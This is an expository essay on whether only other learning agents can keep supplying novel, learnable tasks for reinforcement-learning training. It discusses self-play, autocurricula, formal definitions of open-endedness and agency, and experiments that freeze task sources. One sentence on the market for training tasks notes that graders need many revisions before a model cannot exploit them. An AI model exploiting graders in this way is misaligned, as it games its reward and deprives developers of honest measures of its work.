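# Are Other Learning Agents the Only Source of Open-Ended Novelty for Training?

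## The claim and the argument for it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment and receives observations and a numerical reward in return. The environment is everything outside the agent, which might be a maze, a board game, or a computer with a faulty program to repair. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation, and training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high reward become more frequent. For example, an agent in a maze might receive one point for reaching the exit and nothing otherwise. It wanders at first, but after enough runs its policy takes it straight to the exit, and further runs change nothing.

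An agent improves only while its experience contains something it has not yet learned, so to keep improving it needs a supply of new things to learn. One source is a curriculum, a sequence of tasks that directs learning, usually from easy to hard, but somebody has to write it. Another is self-play, in which the agent trains with or against itself or an earlier copy of itself, so its partner or opponent improves as it does. TD-Gammon, the first program to play backgammon competitively with human experts, and AlphaZero, a chess, shogi and Go program from the AI company DeepMind, both learned this way.

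Successes like these suggest that agents keep learning because of other learners. The strong form of this claim is that only other learning agents can keep supplying open-ended novelty for training. "Open-ended" means that the process keeps producing things that are both new and learnable, with no known end. The weak form is that other learning agents are the best source, though there may be others.

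### How language models learn from checked tasks

The supply of new tasks has become a practical concern because of how companies now train language models. A model first learns to predict text from a very large amount of human writing. Developers then train it by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes one such run. DeepSeek-AI, a Chinese company, took a model that had just finished the text-prediction stage and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic, with no worked solutions to imitate. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and fixed rules scored them. A mathematical answer had to appear in a set place, such as a box, so that a program could compare it with the correct one. For code, a compiler ran the answer against prepared tests. The model also earned reward for marking off its reasoning in the required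 format. Over 10,400 training steps, its average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The training rule compares the 16 answers with one another. If $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, the "advantage" of that answer is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

where "std" is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards differ. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose, leaving the format reward aside, that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If 4 of the 16 are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right, every reward equals the mean and the top of the fraction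 is zero. The same happens if all 16 are wrong. In either case the model gets no signal about which answers were better.

A task is therefore useful for training only from when the model sometimes succeeds at it until the model always does. Barber and Denain, in an early 2026 post for the research group Epoch AI, drew on interviews with 18 people who build or use such tasks. Several wanted a model to succeed on at least 2 to 3% of attempts before they would train on a task. By one account, a developer might discard a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. As a model improves, it uses up the tasks its developers have prepared more quickly.

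### The solitary Go player

The best-known statement of the case for other learners, *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), predates this kind of training. It begins with a game in which one player places black stones on a 19 by 19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best plan is to line the edge, which takes 72 stones. Once a learner finds this plan by trial and error, it has nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the white stones hinder black's expansion, and the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

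Both games use the same board and stones. In Go, though, the value of a black move depends on an opponent who is also trying to win and who will play differently once black's plan becomes familiar. If white followed a fixed routine, black would soon learn the best reply to it and be back where the solitary player was. A second player is therefore not enough, and the claim is limited to other agents that learn.

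Leibo and colleagues, all then at DeepMind, call the lone player a "solipsist" and argue that much AI research had fallen into the same position. They define intelligence as the ability to adapt to a diverse set of complex environments. On that definition, a solitary agent can become more intelligent only if someone keeps supplying more varied and complex environments. Researchers had been building these by hand, as 3D simulations in which agents learned to navigate mazes, forage over rough ground and take tests borrowed from psychology. The work is slow and resembles video game design. Researchers in the field call the engineering problem of generating large numbers of interesting environments the "problem problem".

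They propose to solve this by letting agents set one another's problems. In a game with two players, as long as the first player sticks to one strategy, the second may get the same result whatever he does, and so has no reason to change. When the first player switches strategy, some of his options become better than others. He now has to find a best response and learn to carry it out, one elementary action after another. Once he has done so, her strategy may no longer be her best, and she has a reason to switch again. Leibo and colleagues call each such change in the relative value of a player's policies a challenge. A series of challenges that arises in this way, with no designer choosing the order, is an autocurriculum.

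Among other learners, an agent can follow the policy it currently rates highest and still end up in new situations, because the others have changed what that policy leads to. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation". Textbook accounts of reinforcement learning instead describe a trade-off between exploiting the best-known action and exploring others in case they turn out better. An agent in a fixed world that only exploits will settle into a routine, so designers have to build exploration in, for example by rewarding the agent for reaching unfamiliar states.

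Leibo and colleagues expect cooperation, as well as rivalry, to generate a sequence of challenges, each growing out of the solution to the last. For example, people who share a fishery each gain by taking more fish than the stock can sustain. If they agree to punish overfishing, each would prefer that someone else did the punishing, and any arrangement for sharing that burden is open to the same kind of free riding.

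### From absorbing data to generating it

Five years later, after large language models had transformed the field, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, again including Leibo, restated the case in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024). They first observe that models have improved as their training datasets have grown. Those datasets come from outside the model, which can learn only the relationships they contain. An algorithm trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment could not have predicted its result, which helped to bring about quantum physics. Models are also beginning to consume text faster than people write it. They argue that the bottleneck in AI is therefore moving from absorbing data to generating novel data.

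A reinforcement learning agent in a simulator can produce data indefinitely, but Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues argue that agents in small, unchanging worlds converge on repeating the same actions in the same states, so the data contain nothing new and learning stagnates. The problem is worse for a language model trained naively on its own output, because rare cases drop out of the data.

The same concern with data made self-play attractive to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said self-play had offered a way to create models using computing power alone. He also called its past form "too narrow", useful for negotiation, conflict and strategy but not for much else. He thought self-play was now used in a different form, where one model has an incentive to find mistakes in another's work.

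What Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues want from artificial systems is "compounding innovation", in which each new behaviour generates data from which agents can learn further new behaviours. They find three social sources of it in biology:

- Collective living. Animals that have no particular relationship with one another still compete for food and space. The pressure drives some of them towards resources that others have overlooked, and it draws predators and prey into arms races.
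- Social relationships. Once individuals recognise one another, they can imitate, form alliances, return favours and cheat. An individual that gets better at predicting its companions gives them a reason to become less predictable.
- Major evolutionary transitions. Separate individuals sometimes combine into a larger unit, as single cells did in the first animals. The larger unit then shapes what its members experience, so that they specialise and cooperate. Human culture, which language allows to accumulate over generations, is the example closest to what AI researchers hope to reproduce.

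Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues see limits in all of these mechanisms. Simulated populations under competition usually converge to an equilibrium or a cycle. Imitation spreads only behaviour that some other agent already shows, and where innovation is costly, imitators can outcompete innovators. Larger units tend to simplify their members to control them, which probably reduces the novelty the members can generate. They recommend combining the mechanisms, and claim only that a combined system is more likely to succeed than any one mechanism has been so far.

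### The argument in four premises

Neither group lays out a formal argument. Put in order, and pushed as far as it will go, the reasoning comes to this:

1. A learner eventually exhausts a fixed world, that is, an environment whose rules do not change and which contains no other learner.
2. People cannot build new environments fast enough to make up the shortfall.
3. Learners that interact keep renewing one another's tasks.
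4. Nothing else does.

If all four premises hold, the strong form of the claim follows. Without the last premise, the argument shows only that other learners are one lasting source of novelty. Establishing the weak form would then require showing that other learners do better than the alternatives.

The market for training tasks gives some support to the premise about human builders. Barber and Denain's interviewees said a typical task costs $200 to $2,000. A replica of a website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee put a faithful copy of a complex product, such as the messaging service Slack, at about $300,000. Their main complaint was that quality is hard to maintain as production grows. Good managers for the contractors are scarce, and a grader needs many rounds of revision before a model cannot exploit it.

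These figures don't show that human builders have reached a limit. Barber and Denain cite an estimate from Mechanize, a company in the field, that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each task during training, which is more than most tasks cost to write. Developers could therefore pay for many more tasks if they could find people to make them well. A program that wrote and checked tasks would avoid the need to find such people, so the strong form of the claim depends entirely on the premise that only other learning agents can supply open-ended novelty.

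### Whether anyone defends "only"

Leibo and colleagues hypothesize that multi-agent systems "sometimes" produce a curriculum on their own, and that its challenges may become more complex "under certain conditions". They warn that nothing guarantees a continuing supply of new challenges, since rivals can cycle through the same strategies. When they ask whether autocurricula will generate enough variety to solve the problem problem, they answer "Perhaps not" and list the matter among their outstanding questions. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues write that "contemporary multi-agent algorithms still fail at compounding innovation". They also acknowledge other ways to keep an agent exploring, such as environments that adapt to the agent and rewards for curiosity. They object that with curiosity, a designer still has to decide which direction the exploration should take.

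Other proponents are just as careful. *Multi-Agent Interaction and Online Optimization in RL*, a 2019 talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, claims in its abstract only that multi-agent interaction "holds promise" of open-ended growth in complexity. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) reject the old picture of a single mind bootstrapping itself to godlike intelligence. One can reject that picture and still think novelty has many sources.

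The nearest thing to a defence of "only" comes from artificial life, the study of evolution in simulated worlds. In *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros and Stanley (2014) propose four necessary conditions for open-ended evolution. One is that newly evolved individuals create new ways for others to survive and reproduce, as trees did for giraffes. They write that evolution itself is "the only viable generator" of such opportunities, because no human designer could devise an endless series of tasks. They present this as a hypothesis, and it concerns evolving populations, whose members need not learn anything during their lives. Their reason also doesn't fully support their conclusion, because it rules out a human designer but not an automatic process that generates tasks by some means other than evolution.

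Taylor (2015), in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, comes close to the same position but allows an exception. He argues that evolution continues only if organisms face a changing adaptive landscape, meaning that which traits are advantageous changes over time. In nature, other evolving organisms cause this change. But Taylor adds that a species can also meet new conditions by spreading into a new environment, which requires no other learner. A defender of the strong form could answer that a fixed world has a limited number of environments to spread into.

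*General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2022) holds that increasingly general intelligence arises if and only if open-ended exploration supports it. Open-ended exploration here means a continuing search across environments for challenges at the boundary of what the agent can do. Those challenges might come from another learner or from any other process able to find them, so the paper's explicit "if and only if" is not a claim about other learners in particular.

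None of these writers, then, defends the exclusive form for the training of AI systems. It is a stronger version of their view, and it is easier to test, because it would be refuted by a single process that contains no other learner but keeps producing new, learnable tasks. Settling the weak form would take comparisons in which the same learner, with the same amount of computing, trains once among other learners and once on the best alternative supply of tasks.

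## What counts as open-ended novelty

Whether a process without other learners can keep producing new, learnable tasks depends on what "new" and "learnable" mean, and researchers have defined them differently. Four cases bring out the differences:

- a screen of random noise
- one maze that the agent has already solved
- an endless stream of random mazes of one kind
- Go against an opponent who keeps improving

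Noise changes constantly, but an agent can't learn anything from it. A maze offers nothing new once the agent has solved it, and the same is true of a solitary version of Go in which one player places black stones. Proponents of the claim that only other learning agents supply open-ended novelty have in mind cases like Go against an improving opponent. Randomly generated mazes are harder to classify because each one is different but they all pose the same kind of problem.

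### Harder to predict, yet learnable

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) defines open-endedness in terms of prediction. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which can be of any kind, such as mazes, scientific papers, or the successive policies of an agent in training. An observer models the system from the first $t$ artifacts and uses that model to predict a later one, number $T$. The error of that prediction is $\ell(t,T)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes its average over chance.

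The system is novel if

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

If the observer's model is frozen at any moment, then for every future artifact there is a later one that the frozen model would predict less well.

The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t'\ \text{with}\ t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

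In words, the more of the history the observer has seen, the better it predicts any given artifact. A system is open-ended for that observer if and only if it is both novel and learnable.

Suppose an observer who has seen 10 artifacts has an expected error of 3 when predicting the 20th. Novelty requires that the observer, still having seen only those 10, would have an expected error above 3 on some artifact after the 20th. Learnability requires that the observer's expected error on the 20th falls below 3 once they have seen 15 artifacts.

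Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a student who follows the papers of a research laboratory. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics will find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics even harder, but reading the earlier papers helps with predicting the later ones. The student also pays attention to the method and ignores the font. Choosing what to predict, and therefore how to measure error, already settles what interests the observer, so the definition never mentions "interesting" outputs.

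The learnability condition is demanding because each new artifact must improve the prediction of every later one. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a weaker version, in which more history only rarely makes a prediction worse. Other researchers have used the original condition. *ROTATE* (2025) applies it to a method for training agents to work with unfamiliar partners, and *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) bases its account of the risks on it.

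### Open-ended, continual and lifelong learning

Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) earlier proposed a looser condition in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*. An observer considers a process open-ended if, at any point in time, it will later produce something new to that observer. The observer may be a person or an algorithm that measures how much things differ. Such a process must produce infinitely many distinct things, because a finite supply would run out.

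They wanted to separate open-ended learning from continual learning, which *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) had just defined. That paper starts from a set of basic behaviours, such as all the policies a particular neural network can represent, and describes learning as switching between these behaviours in response to experience. A problem calls for continual learning if none of the best agents ever settles on one behaviour.

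Their example is a small grid world with ten versions, which differ in where the walls and rewards are. At each step there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the version changes, and the agent can't see which one it is in. Over 250 runs, a learner that kept adjusting its estimates by the same fraction forever earned more reward than one that made smaller and smaller adjustments until it stopped.

Sigaud and colleagues object that such a world need not produce anything new. If the same ten versions keep returning, an agent with a good memory could learn all ten solutions and then stop learning. The agents in the example keep learning only because they forget, whereas open-ended learning never stops because there is always more to learn.

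Abel and colleagues' framework can accommodate this objection, but only by making the classification depend on which behaviours count as basic. An agent that remembers all ten solutions, and works out from recent events which one it needs, follows a single fixed rule. Whether it is still "learning" depends on whether that rule is in the set of basic behaviours. Abel and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, a different choice of set makes a continual problem non-continual. *Position* (2026), which argues that deployed systems should keep learning, makes the same point about the learning rule. Abel and colleagues argue that the choice is not arbitrary in practice, because memory and computing power limit what an agent can represent.

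Sigaud and colleagues call a continual learner lifelong if it does not forget old skills as it acquires new ones. An agent that relearns a grid world each time it returns there is a continual learner but not a lifelong one.

Sigaud and colleagues admit that their definition lets in some trivial processes. For example, a series of goals in which an agent must count to 1, then to 2, then to 3 and so on would qualify if the observer accepts each larger number as new. It would fail the test of Hughes and colleagues for anyone who has grasped the rule, since that person can predict every later goal. Sigaud and colleagues suggest either more demanding observers or a process that also keeps inventing new kinds of goal. They say the main limitation of their definition is that it does not require the agent to get better at anything.

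### Information an agent can use

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object to both definitions on the grounds that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable policies without learning anything that improves its performance. For example, someone could repaint the walls of a maze every day in a more elaborate pattern that builds on the earlier ones. An observer who tries to predict the patterns could find them novel and learnable forever, but they would not help anyone find the exit.

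Hughes and colleagues could answer that an observer who cares about the exit should predict only what affects the route, so the paint would no longer count as novel. But then the observer has to choose what matters, whereas Zhu and Van Roy derive it from the reward.

They work with bandits, a simple kind of problem named after slot machines. The agent repeatedly chooses an action $A$ and receives a reward, and its choice does not alter the situation it faces next. The unknown facts about the environment are $\theta$, and $\bar r_\theta(A)$ is the average reward for action $A$ if those facts hold. Their Definition 1 sets the bit-equivalent of an expected reward $\rho$ as

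$$B_\rho = \inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)]\ \ge\ \rho} \mathbb{I}(\theta;A)$$

Here $\mathbb{I}(\theta;A)$ is the mutual information between the facts and the action, which measures how much the choice of action reflects knowledge of the facts. The "inf" means the smallest sufficient amount, so the bit-equivalent is the least information about the environment that an agent needs to expect a reward of at least $\rho$.

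For example, suppose one of four buttons gives a reward of 1 on every press and the others give nothing. An agent that doesn't know which button is which can press at random and expect 0.25, so the bit-equivalent of 0.25 is zero. It needs about 0.2 bits of information to expect 0.5, and 2 bits to get the reward every time, because it must then know exactly which button gives it.

Definition 2 averages this quantity over an agent's history. If $\rho_k$ is the expected reward for the $k$-th action of an agent $\pi$, then the agent's average bit-equivalent over $T$ actions is

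$$\overline{B}_T(\pi) = \frac{B_{\rho_1} + B_{\rho_2} + \dots + B_{\rho_T}}{T}$$

Under Definition 3, an environment is open-ended if there is some agent for which

$$\overline{B}_T(\pi) = \Omega(T)$$

$\Omega(T)$ means that the average grows at least in proportion to $T$. When the agent takes ten times as many steps, it must reach rewards that take roughly ten times as much information to earn. The four buttons fail this test, because no agent can use more than 2 bits however long it plays. Zhu and Van Roy prove that several standard bandits fail too, and construct one that passes.

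Researchers also disagree about how fast novelty must grow. Sigaud and colleagues suggest testing an agent by counting the new goals it discovers and extrapolating the curve. They would accept even logarithmic growth, in which each new discovery takes longer than the last but the total has no limit. Zhu and Van Roy would not accept logarithmic growth in the bit-equivalent.

### The four cases compared

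Zhu and Van Roy's definition covers only bandits, so it applies to mazes and Go only by analogy. The table's entries for Sigaud and colleagues assume an observer who counts any difference as new.

| Case | Hughes and colleagues | Sigaud and colleagues | Zhu and Van Roy (by analogy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | No: later pictures are no harder to predict | Yes | No: the noise has no bearing on reward |
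| One solved maze | No | No | No: the route takes a fixed amount of information |
| Random mazes of one kind | No, if the mazes are the artifacts | Yes | No: one general method solves them all |
| Go against an improving opponent | Yes, while the observer can still learn from the play | Yes | Undefined: the opponent changes |

Taken literally, the definition by Sigaud and colleagues would exclude all four. A screen with a fixed number of pixels can show only a finite number of pictures, and there are only finitely many mazes of limited size and ways of playing Go. But Sigaud and colleagues accept that a finite supply may look open-ended to an agent with a finite life, and no agent would live long enough to exhaust these supplies.

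**Random noise** fails the novelty condition. An observer can learn its statistics, but every picture comes from the same distribution, so the observer's model at any given moment has the same expected error on all future pictures. Hughes and colleagues also consider a screen that switches from time to time to a new, arbitrary kind of noise. That may be novel, but it isn't learnable, because earlier kinds of noise don't help the observer predict the next one.

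Noise is a practical problem for agents rewarded for curiosity. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), an agent earned reward for whatever it failed to predict. Even a perfect model can't predict truly random events, so such an agent will seek out the most random events it can find. The researchers tested this by putting a television in a maze and letting the agent change the channel.

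*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) reports a similar test. An agent with a bonus for unfamiliar states spent roughly two to four times as long in a room with a noisy screen as an agent trained to reach a particular goal. It still spent longer there after it had found the goal. But the noise reduced its success rate only slightly more, by about 11%, compared with 8% for the other agent.

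An agent can learn far more from **random mazes** than from noise. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) trained agents on mazes generated by a standard algorithm, each between 3 and 25 cells across. The agents could see only the 9 by 9 patch around them, and even after training on 20,000 mazes, they did considerably worse on mazes they had not seen. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) found that agents in 16 simple video games needed as many as 10,000 generated levels before they played new levels as well as familiar ones. An agent can therefore keep learning from a stream of random levels for a long time.

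Under Hughes and colleagues' definition, the stream of mazes is still never novel, for the same reason that noise isn't. If every maze comes from the same distribution, later mazes are no harder to predict than the next one. The agent's successive policies can count as novel if they are treated as the artifacts instead. An observer may then see new abilities emerge as the agent improves, until it has a method that works on every maze of that kind. After that, the agent only uses a skill it already has on each new maze.

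Game designers know this problem as the "ten thousand bowls of oatmeal", a phrase of Kate Compton's: every bowl is unique, but that doesn't make any of them interesting. Rabii and Cook (2023), in *Why Oatmeal is Cheap*, give a mathematical reason for it. They measure the complexity of an output by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, including any input, that produces it. If a generator's program has length $|G|$ and it can produce $N$ different outputs, then its most complex output has complexity $K^*$, where

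$$\log_2 N \ \le\ K^* \ \le\ |G| + \log_2 N$$

For example, the video game *Minecraft* builds each world from a 64-bit number, which allows up to $2^{64}$ worlds. But a world's complexity can exceed the length of the generating program by at most 64 bits. To go well beyond that, a designer must either write more knowledge into the program or increase the number of possible outputs. Adding outputs is easy, but they usually look alike. More complexity is also not necessarily better for a learner, since random noise is the most complex output by this measure.

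Hughes and colleagues use AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a leading example of an open-ended system. The artifacts are its successive policies, and the observer is a human expert. As AlphaGo trained, it began to play winning moves that professionals would have thought unlikely. Players can study those moves and do better against it, but further training produces policies that beat them again.

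The bit-equivalent does not capture an agent's progress when its opponent improves as fast as it does. Suppose the reward is the share of games won. The agent will win about half its games whether both players are beginners or champions, so its expected reward stays at about 0.5. Since the bit-equivalent depends only on expected reward, it stays constant too, even though the agent now knows far more about Go.

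One could instead measure how much information an agent needs to win half its games against its current opponent, which would grow as the opponent improved. This quantity would still have an upper limit, because Go has a finite number of possible strategies, but no player would come near it. Zhu and Van Roy call an extension to changing environments an important next step. Until someone provides one, the definition that ties novelty most closely to improvement cannot settle a dispute about learning opponents.

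### New to whom

Both Hughes and colleagues and Sigaud and colleagues define open-endedness relative to an observer. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse would find the designs new but could not learn the principles behind them. An alien with vast knowledge of aerospace would understand every design but find none of them new. The system is open-ended only for an observer in between, such as an engineering student.

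In Go, too, an oracle that already knows perfect play would find nothing new in any policy a program develops. An average human player would find the program's moves surprising early in its training, but would eventually become unable to learn from them.

Experts can follow an AI system's discoveries for longer than other people can. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* examines seven decades of professional Go and finds that players may have made better decisions, and played more moves that nobody had played before, after programs such as AlphaGo appeared. In chess, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes an attempt to teach people what AlphaZero had discovered. The researchers extracted concepts from the program, checked that another AI system could learn them, and showed examples to four top grandmasters. The grandmasters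 then chose AlphaZero's moves more often in positions that called for those concepts.

Hughes and colleagues give priority to human observers because they want systems whose discoveries people can use and oversee. For the claim about training, the learner itself is the observer that matters, because it learns nothing from a problem it always fails, however original the problem is. Hughes and colleagues allow for a system that acts as its own observer. In self-play, AlphaGo played against its own policy and learned from the moves that defeated it.

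A learner's limits can also end open-endedness. Hughes and colleagues imagine someone reading ever more complex Wikipedia articles. The reader eventually forgets the early ones and can no longer follow the later ones, so the series stops being learnable even though unread articles remain. A larger memory would prolong the process without any change in the world.

Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if it meets both conditions up to some time horizon, and infinitely open-ended if it meets them over any horizon. They put the horizon at about a month of training for AdA, a DeepMind agent that learned from a very large set of generated tasks. Novelty then began to level off because both the tasks and the size of the agent's neural network were limited.

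Experiments can address whether a system is open-ended once someone specifies the observer, the artifacts and the period. Without those specifications, two people can disagree about whether a world is exhausted and both be right, because a small network may still have plenty to learn from a world that a large one has mastered.

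## What counts as another learning agent

Whether only other learning agents can supply open-ended novelty also depends on what counts as a learning agent. The term clearly covers an opponent that trains alongside the learner, but not a program that generates mazes at random. Many sources of new tasks fall in between, such as a saved copy of the learner or a language model that writes exercises.

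### Wide and narrow readings

Leibo and colleagues, who made the best-known case for other learners, use the term "adaptive unit" for anything that evolves or learns, such as a species, a trained agent or a society whose culture changes. They chose a broad term because they think many of the same principles apply to slow adaptation through genes and fast adaptation through learning. For example, early photosynthesising organisms produced most of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and so set the conditions for all the later species that depend on it, without having to learn anything during their lives.

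Adaptive units can also contain other adaptive units, as a community contains people. Leibo and colleagues therefore distinguish between challenges posed by rivals at the same level and challenges that arise inside a unit when its parts compete or fail to coordinate. An insect colony faces an internal challenge when some workers start to reproduce for themselves. By the same reasoning, a single learner made of several adapting parts could challenge itself, so the word "other" in the claim would mean very little.

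On a narrow reading, another learning agent must be separate from the learner, have its own objective, and change its behaviour in response to experience while the learner trains. A rival Go program in training meets all three conditions. A species doesn't obviously have an objective, and it changes through selection even if its members never learn.

### A formal criterion of agency

It is often hard to tell whether a system has an objective. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experimental test. The paper defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

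Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slips the opposite way. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability $q = 0.9$, and otherwise in the left-hand one. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

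If it goes left, its chance is 0.30. Suppose an experimenter puts the cheese on the right only 10% of the time and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. The two chances swap, so a mouse that wants the cheese will start going left. The experimenter must also check that the mouse stops responding to the cheese's location when the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up. Otherwise the mouse might be reacting for some reason other than what its choice can achieve.

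Whether a system counts as an agent depends on whether we include the process that created it. If someone replaced a heater with a cooler, the thermostat would not adapt, but its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with its creation process is. Likewise, they consider the process of training with reinforcement learning an agent, but generally not the policy left after training stops.

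The number of agents in a system also depends on how finely one describes it. In a common design called actor-critic, the critic predicts the reward for each action and the actor uses those predictions to choose actions. Kenton and colleagues count two agents here, because the critic aims for accurate predictions and the actor aims for actions that the critic rates highly. They count only one when they describe the same system more coarsely. Their method also counts a human and a robot that share an objective as one agent, which they regard as an error to correct in future work.

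*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of dependence is unavoidable. The paper adopts a definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. It argues that anyone applying these conditions must make an arbitrary choice for each one. For instance, one could say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. If the paper is right, there is no neutral answer to whether a program that generates game levels is an agent, though researchers can still agree on a definition and apply it consistently.

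### Eight possible sources of new tasks

The table applies both readings to eight sources.

| Source | Wide reading: does it adapt? | Narrow reading: is it a separate learner with its own objective? |
|---|---|---|
| Live opponent in training | Yes | Yes |
| Frozen earlier copy of the learner | No | No |
| Second role of the same model | Yes | Yes, if a separate objective is enough |
| Generator trained to find hard levels | Yes | Yes |
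| Blind evolutionary search over levels | Yes | Doubtful: it selects levels but has no model of their effects |
| Frozen language model that writes tasks | Only if the learner's results influence later tasks | No, if learning requires a change in its parameters |
| Random sampler | No | No |
| Human engineers | Yes | Yes |

A frozen copy of the learner is part of a fixed world, like a Go opponent who follows a set routine. Self-play keeps the world changing by adding newer copies as training continues. Leibo and colleagues note that successful methods generally also keep many varied older copies, so that the learner does not forget how to beat them. The collection changes only because the learner improves.

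In other forms of self-play, one model takes both roles. In *SPIRAL* (2025), a language model plays both sides of competitive games with a single set of parameters, so any improvement immediately makes its opponent stronger. In *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), one model writes questions that require a search engine and then answers them. Its reward for writing a question increases with how often it answers incorrectly, and its reward for answering is higher when it answers correctly.

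These systems contain one agent if a separate agent needs its own parameters, and two if it only needs its own objective. Defenders of the claim need the looser rule, under which a second role of the same model counts as another agent. AlphaZero, one of their best examples, learned by playing against itself, so under the stricter rule it would count as a system that improved without another agent.

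A generator that earns reward for finding hard levels meets the narrow conditions even though it never plays the game. Blind evolutionary search is a more doubtful case. It changes levels at random and keeps those that score well, without predicting which changes will help. The search as a whole might pass Kenton and colleagues' test, because it would keep different levels if levels affected the learner differently. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on their test but also requires that an agent can represent how its actions lead to outcomes, a requirement blind search would not meet.

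A frozen language model that always receives the same instruction draws tasks from a fixed distribution, much as a random sampler does. If the model also receives the learner's results before it writes the next task, that distribution can change. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) proposes a definition of agency that excludes programs with a fixed policy but includes systems that keep context across conversations and adapt to feedback. A language model with frozen parameters could qualify as part of such a system.

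Human engineers count as other learning agents on either reading, so the tasks they write are not a counterexample to the claim. The argument for the claim instead excludes human engineers because they can't build environments fast enough.

### How the reading changes the claim

If everything adaptive counts as a learning agent, the claim is close to trivial. A source can keep teaching an improving learner only if it has enough variety from the start or changes usefully over time. Almost anything that changes usefully is adaptive, so the claim means little more than that unchanging sources eventually run out. If the process that created the source counts too, the claim excludes nothing, because even the random sampler had a human author.

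If only separate learners with their own objectives count as learning agents, the claim could be false. A frozen language model that kept producing new, learnable levels would refute it. So would an evolutionary search that did this, unless defenders widened the term again to include the search.

Evidence for the wide version may not support the narrow one. For example, the history of atmospheric oxygen shows that evolving organisms can create new conditions for one another, but it doesn't show that an AI system in training needs a reward-seeking rival. The narrow version is also more useful to a developer deciding whether to use computing power for a population of rivals or for a program that searches for levels.

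### Freezing the source

An experimenter can test whether a source's adaptation matters without first deciding whether the source is an agent. The experimenter freezes the source while the learner continues to train, then compares this run with one in which both keep changing. If the learner plateaus only when the source is frozen, the source's adaptation was necessary for further progress in that setting.

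Biologists have used the same design with living organisms. *Host–Pathogen Coevolution* describes an experiment on a bacterium and the host it infects. In three treatments, the host evolved either alone, with a pathogen that could also evolve, or with an ancestral pathogen that the researchers took from frozen stock at each transfer. In the other two, the pathogen evolved either alone or with ancestral hosts that did not evolve. The populations that evolved alone showed how much adaptation was due to laboratory conditions.

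*What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* reviews a similar experiment by Paterson and colleagues on a virus that infects bacteria. The virus evolved significantly faster at the molecular level when the bacteria could also evolve than when they came from frozen stocks. This shows that a changing partner can speed up adaptation. The strong form of the claim also requires that adaptation to an unchanging partner eventually stops.

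Researchers have run freezing tests on language models too. In one, Lu and colleagues froze the question writer. The solver was soon answering about 90% of the writer's questions correctly, and its scores on outside tests rose and then fell. But readers can misread such a result in several ways.

A learner can stop improving even when no model is frozen. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 15 rounds of R-Zero, a method that trains one model to write questions and another to answer them. Accuracy peaked in round 4 and began to decline in round 9. Someone who froze the question writer in round 4 without a comparison run might have blamed the freeze for a plateau that would have happened anyway. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) also reports that question writers can stagnate early while they are still being trained.

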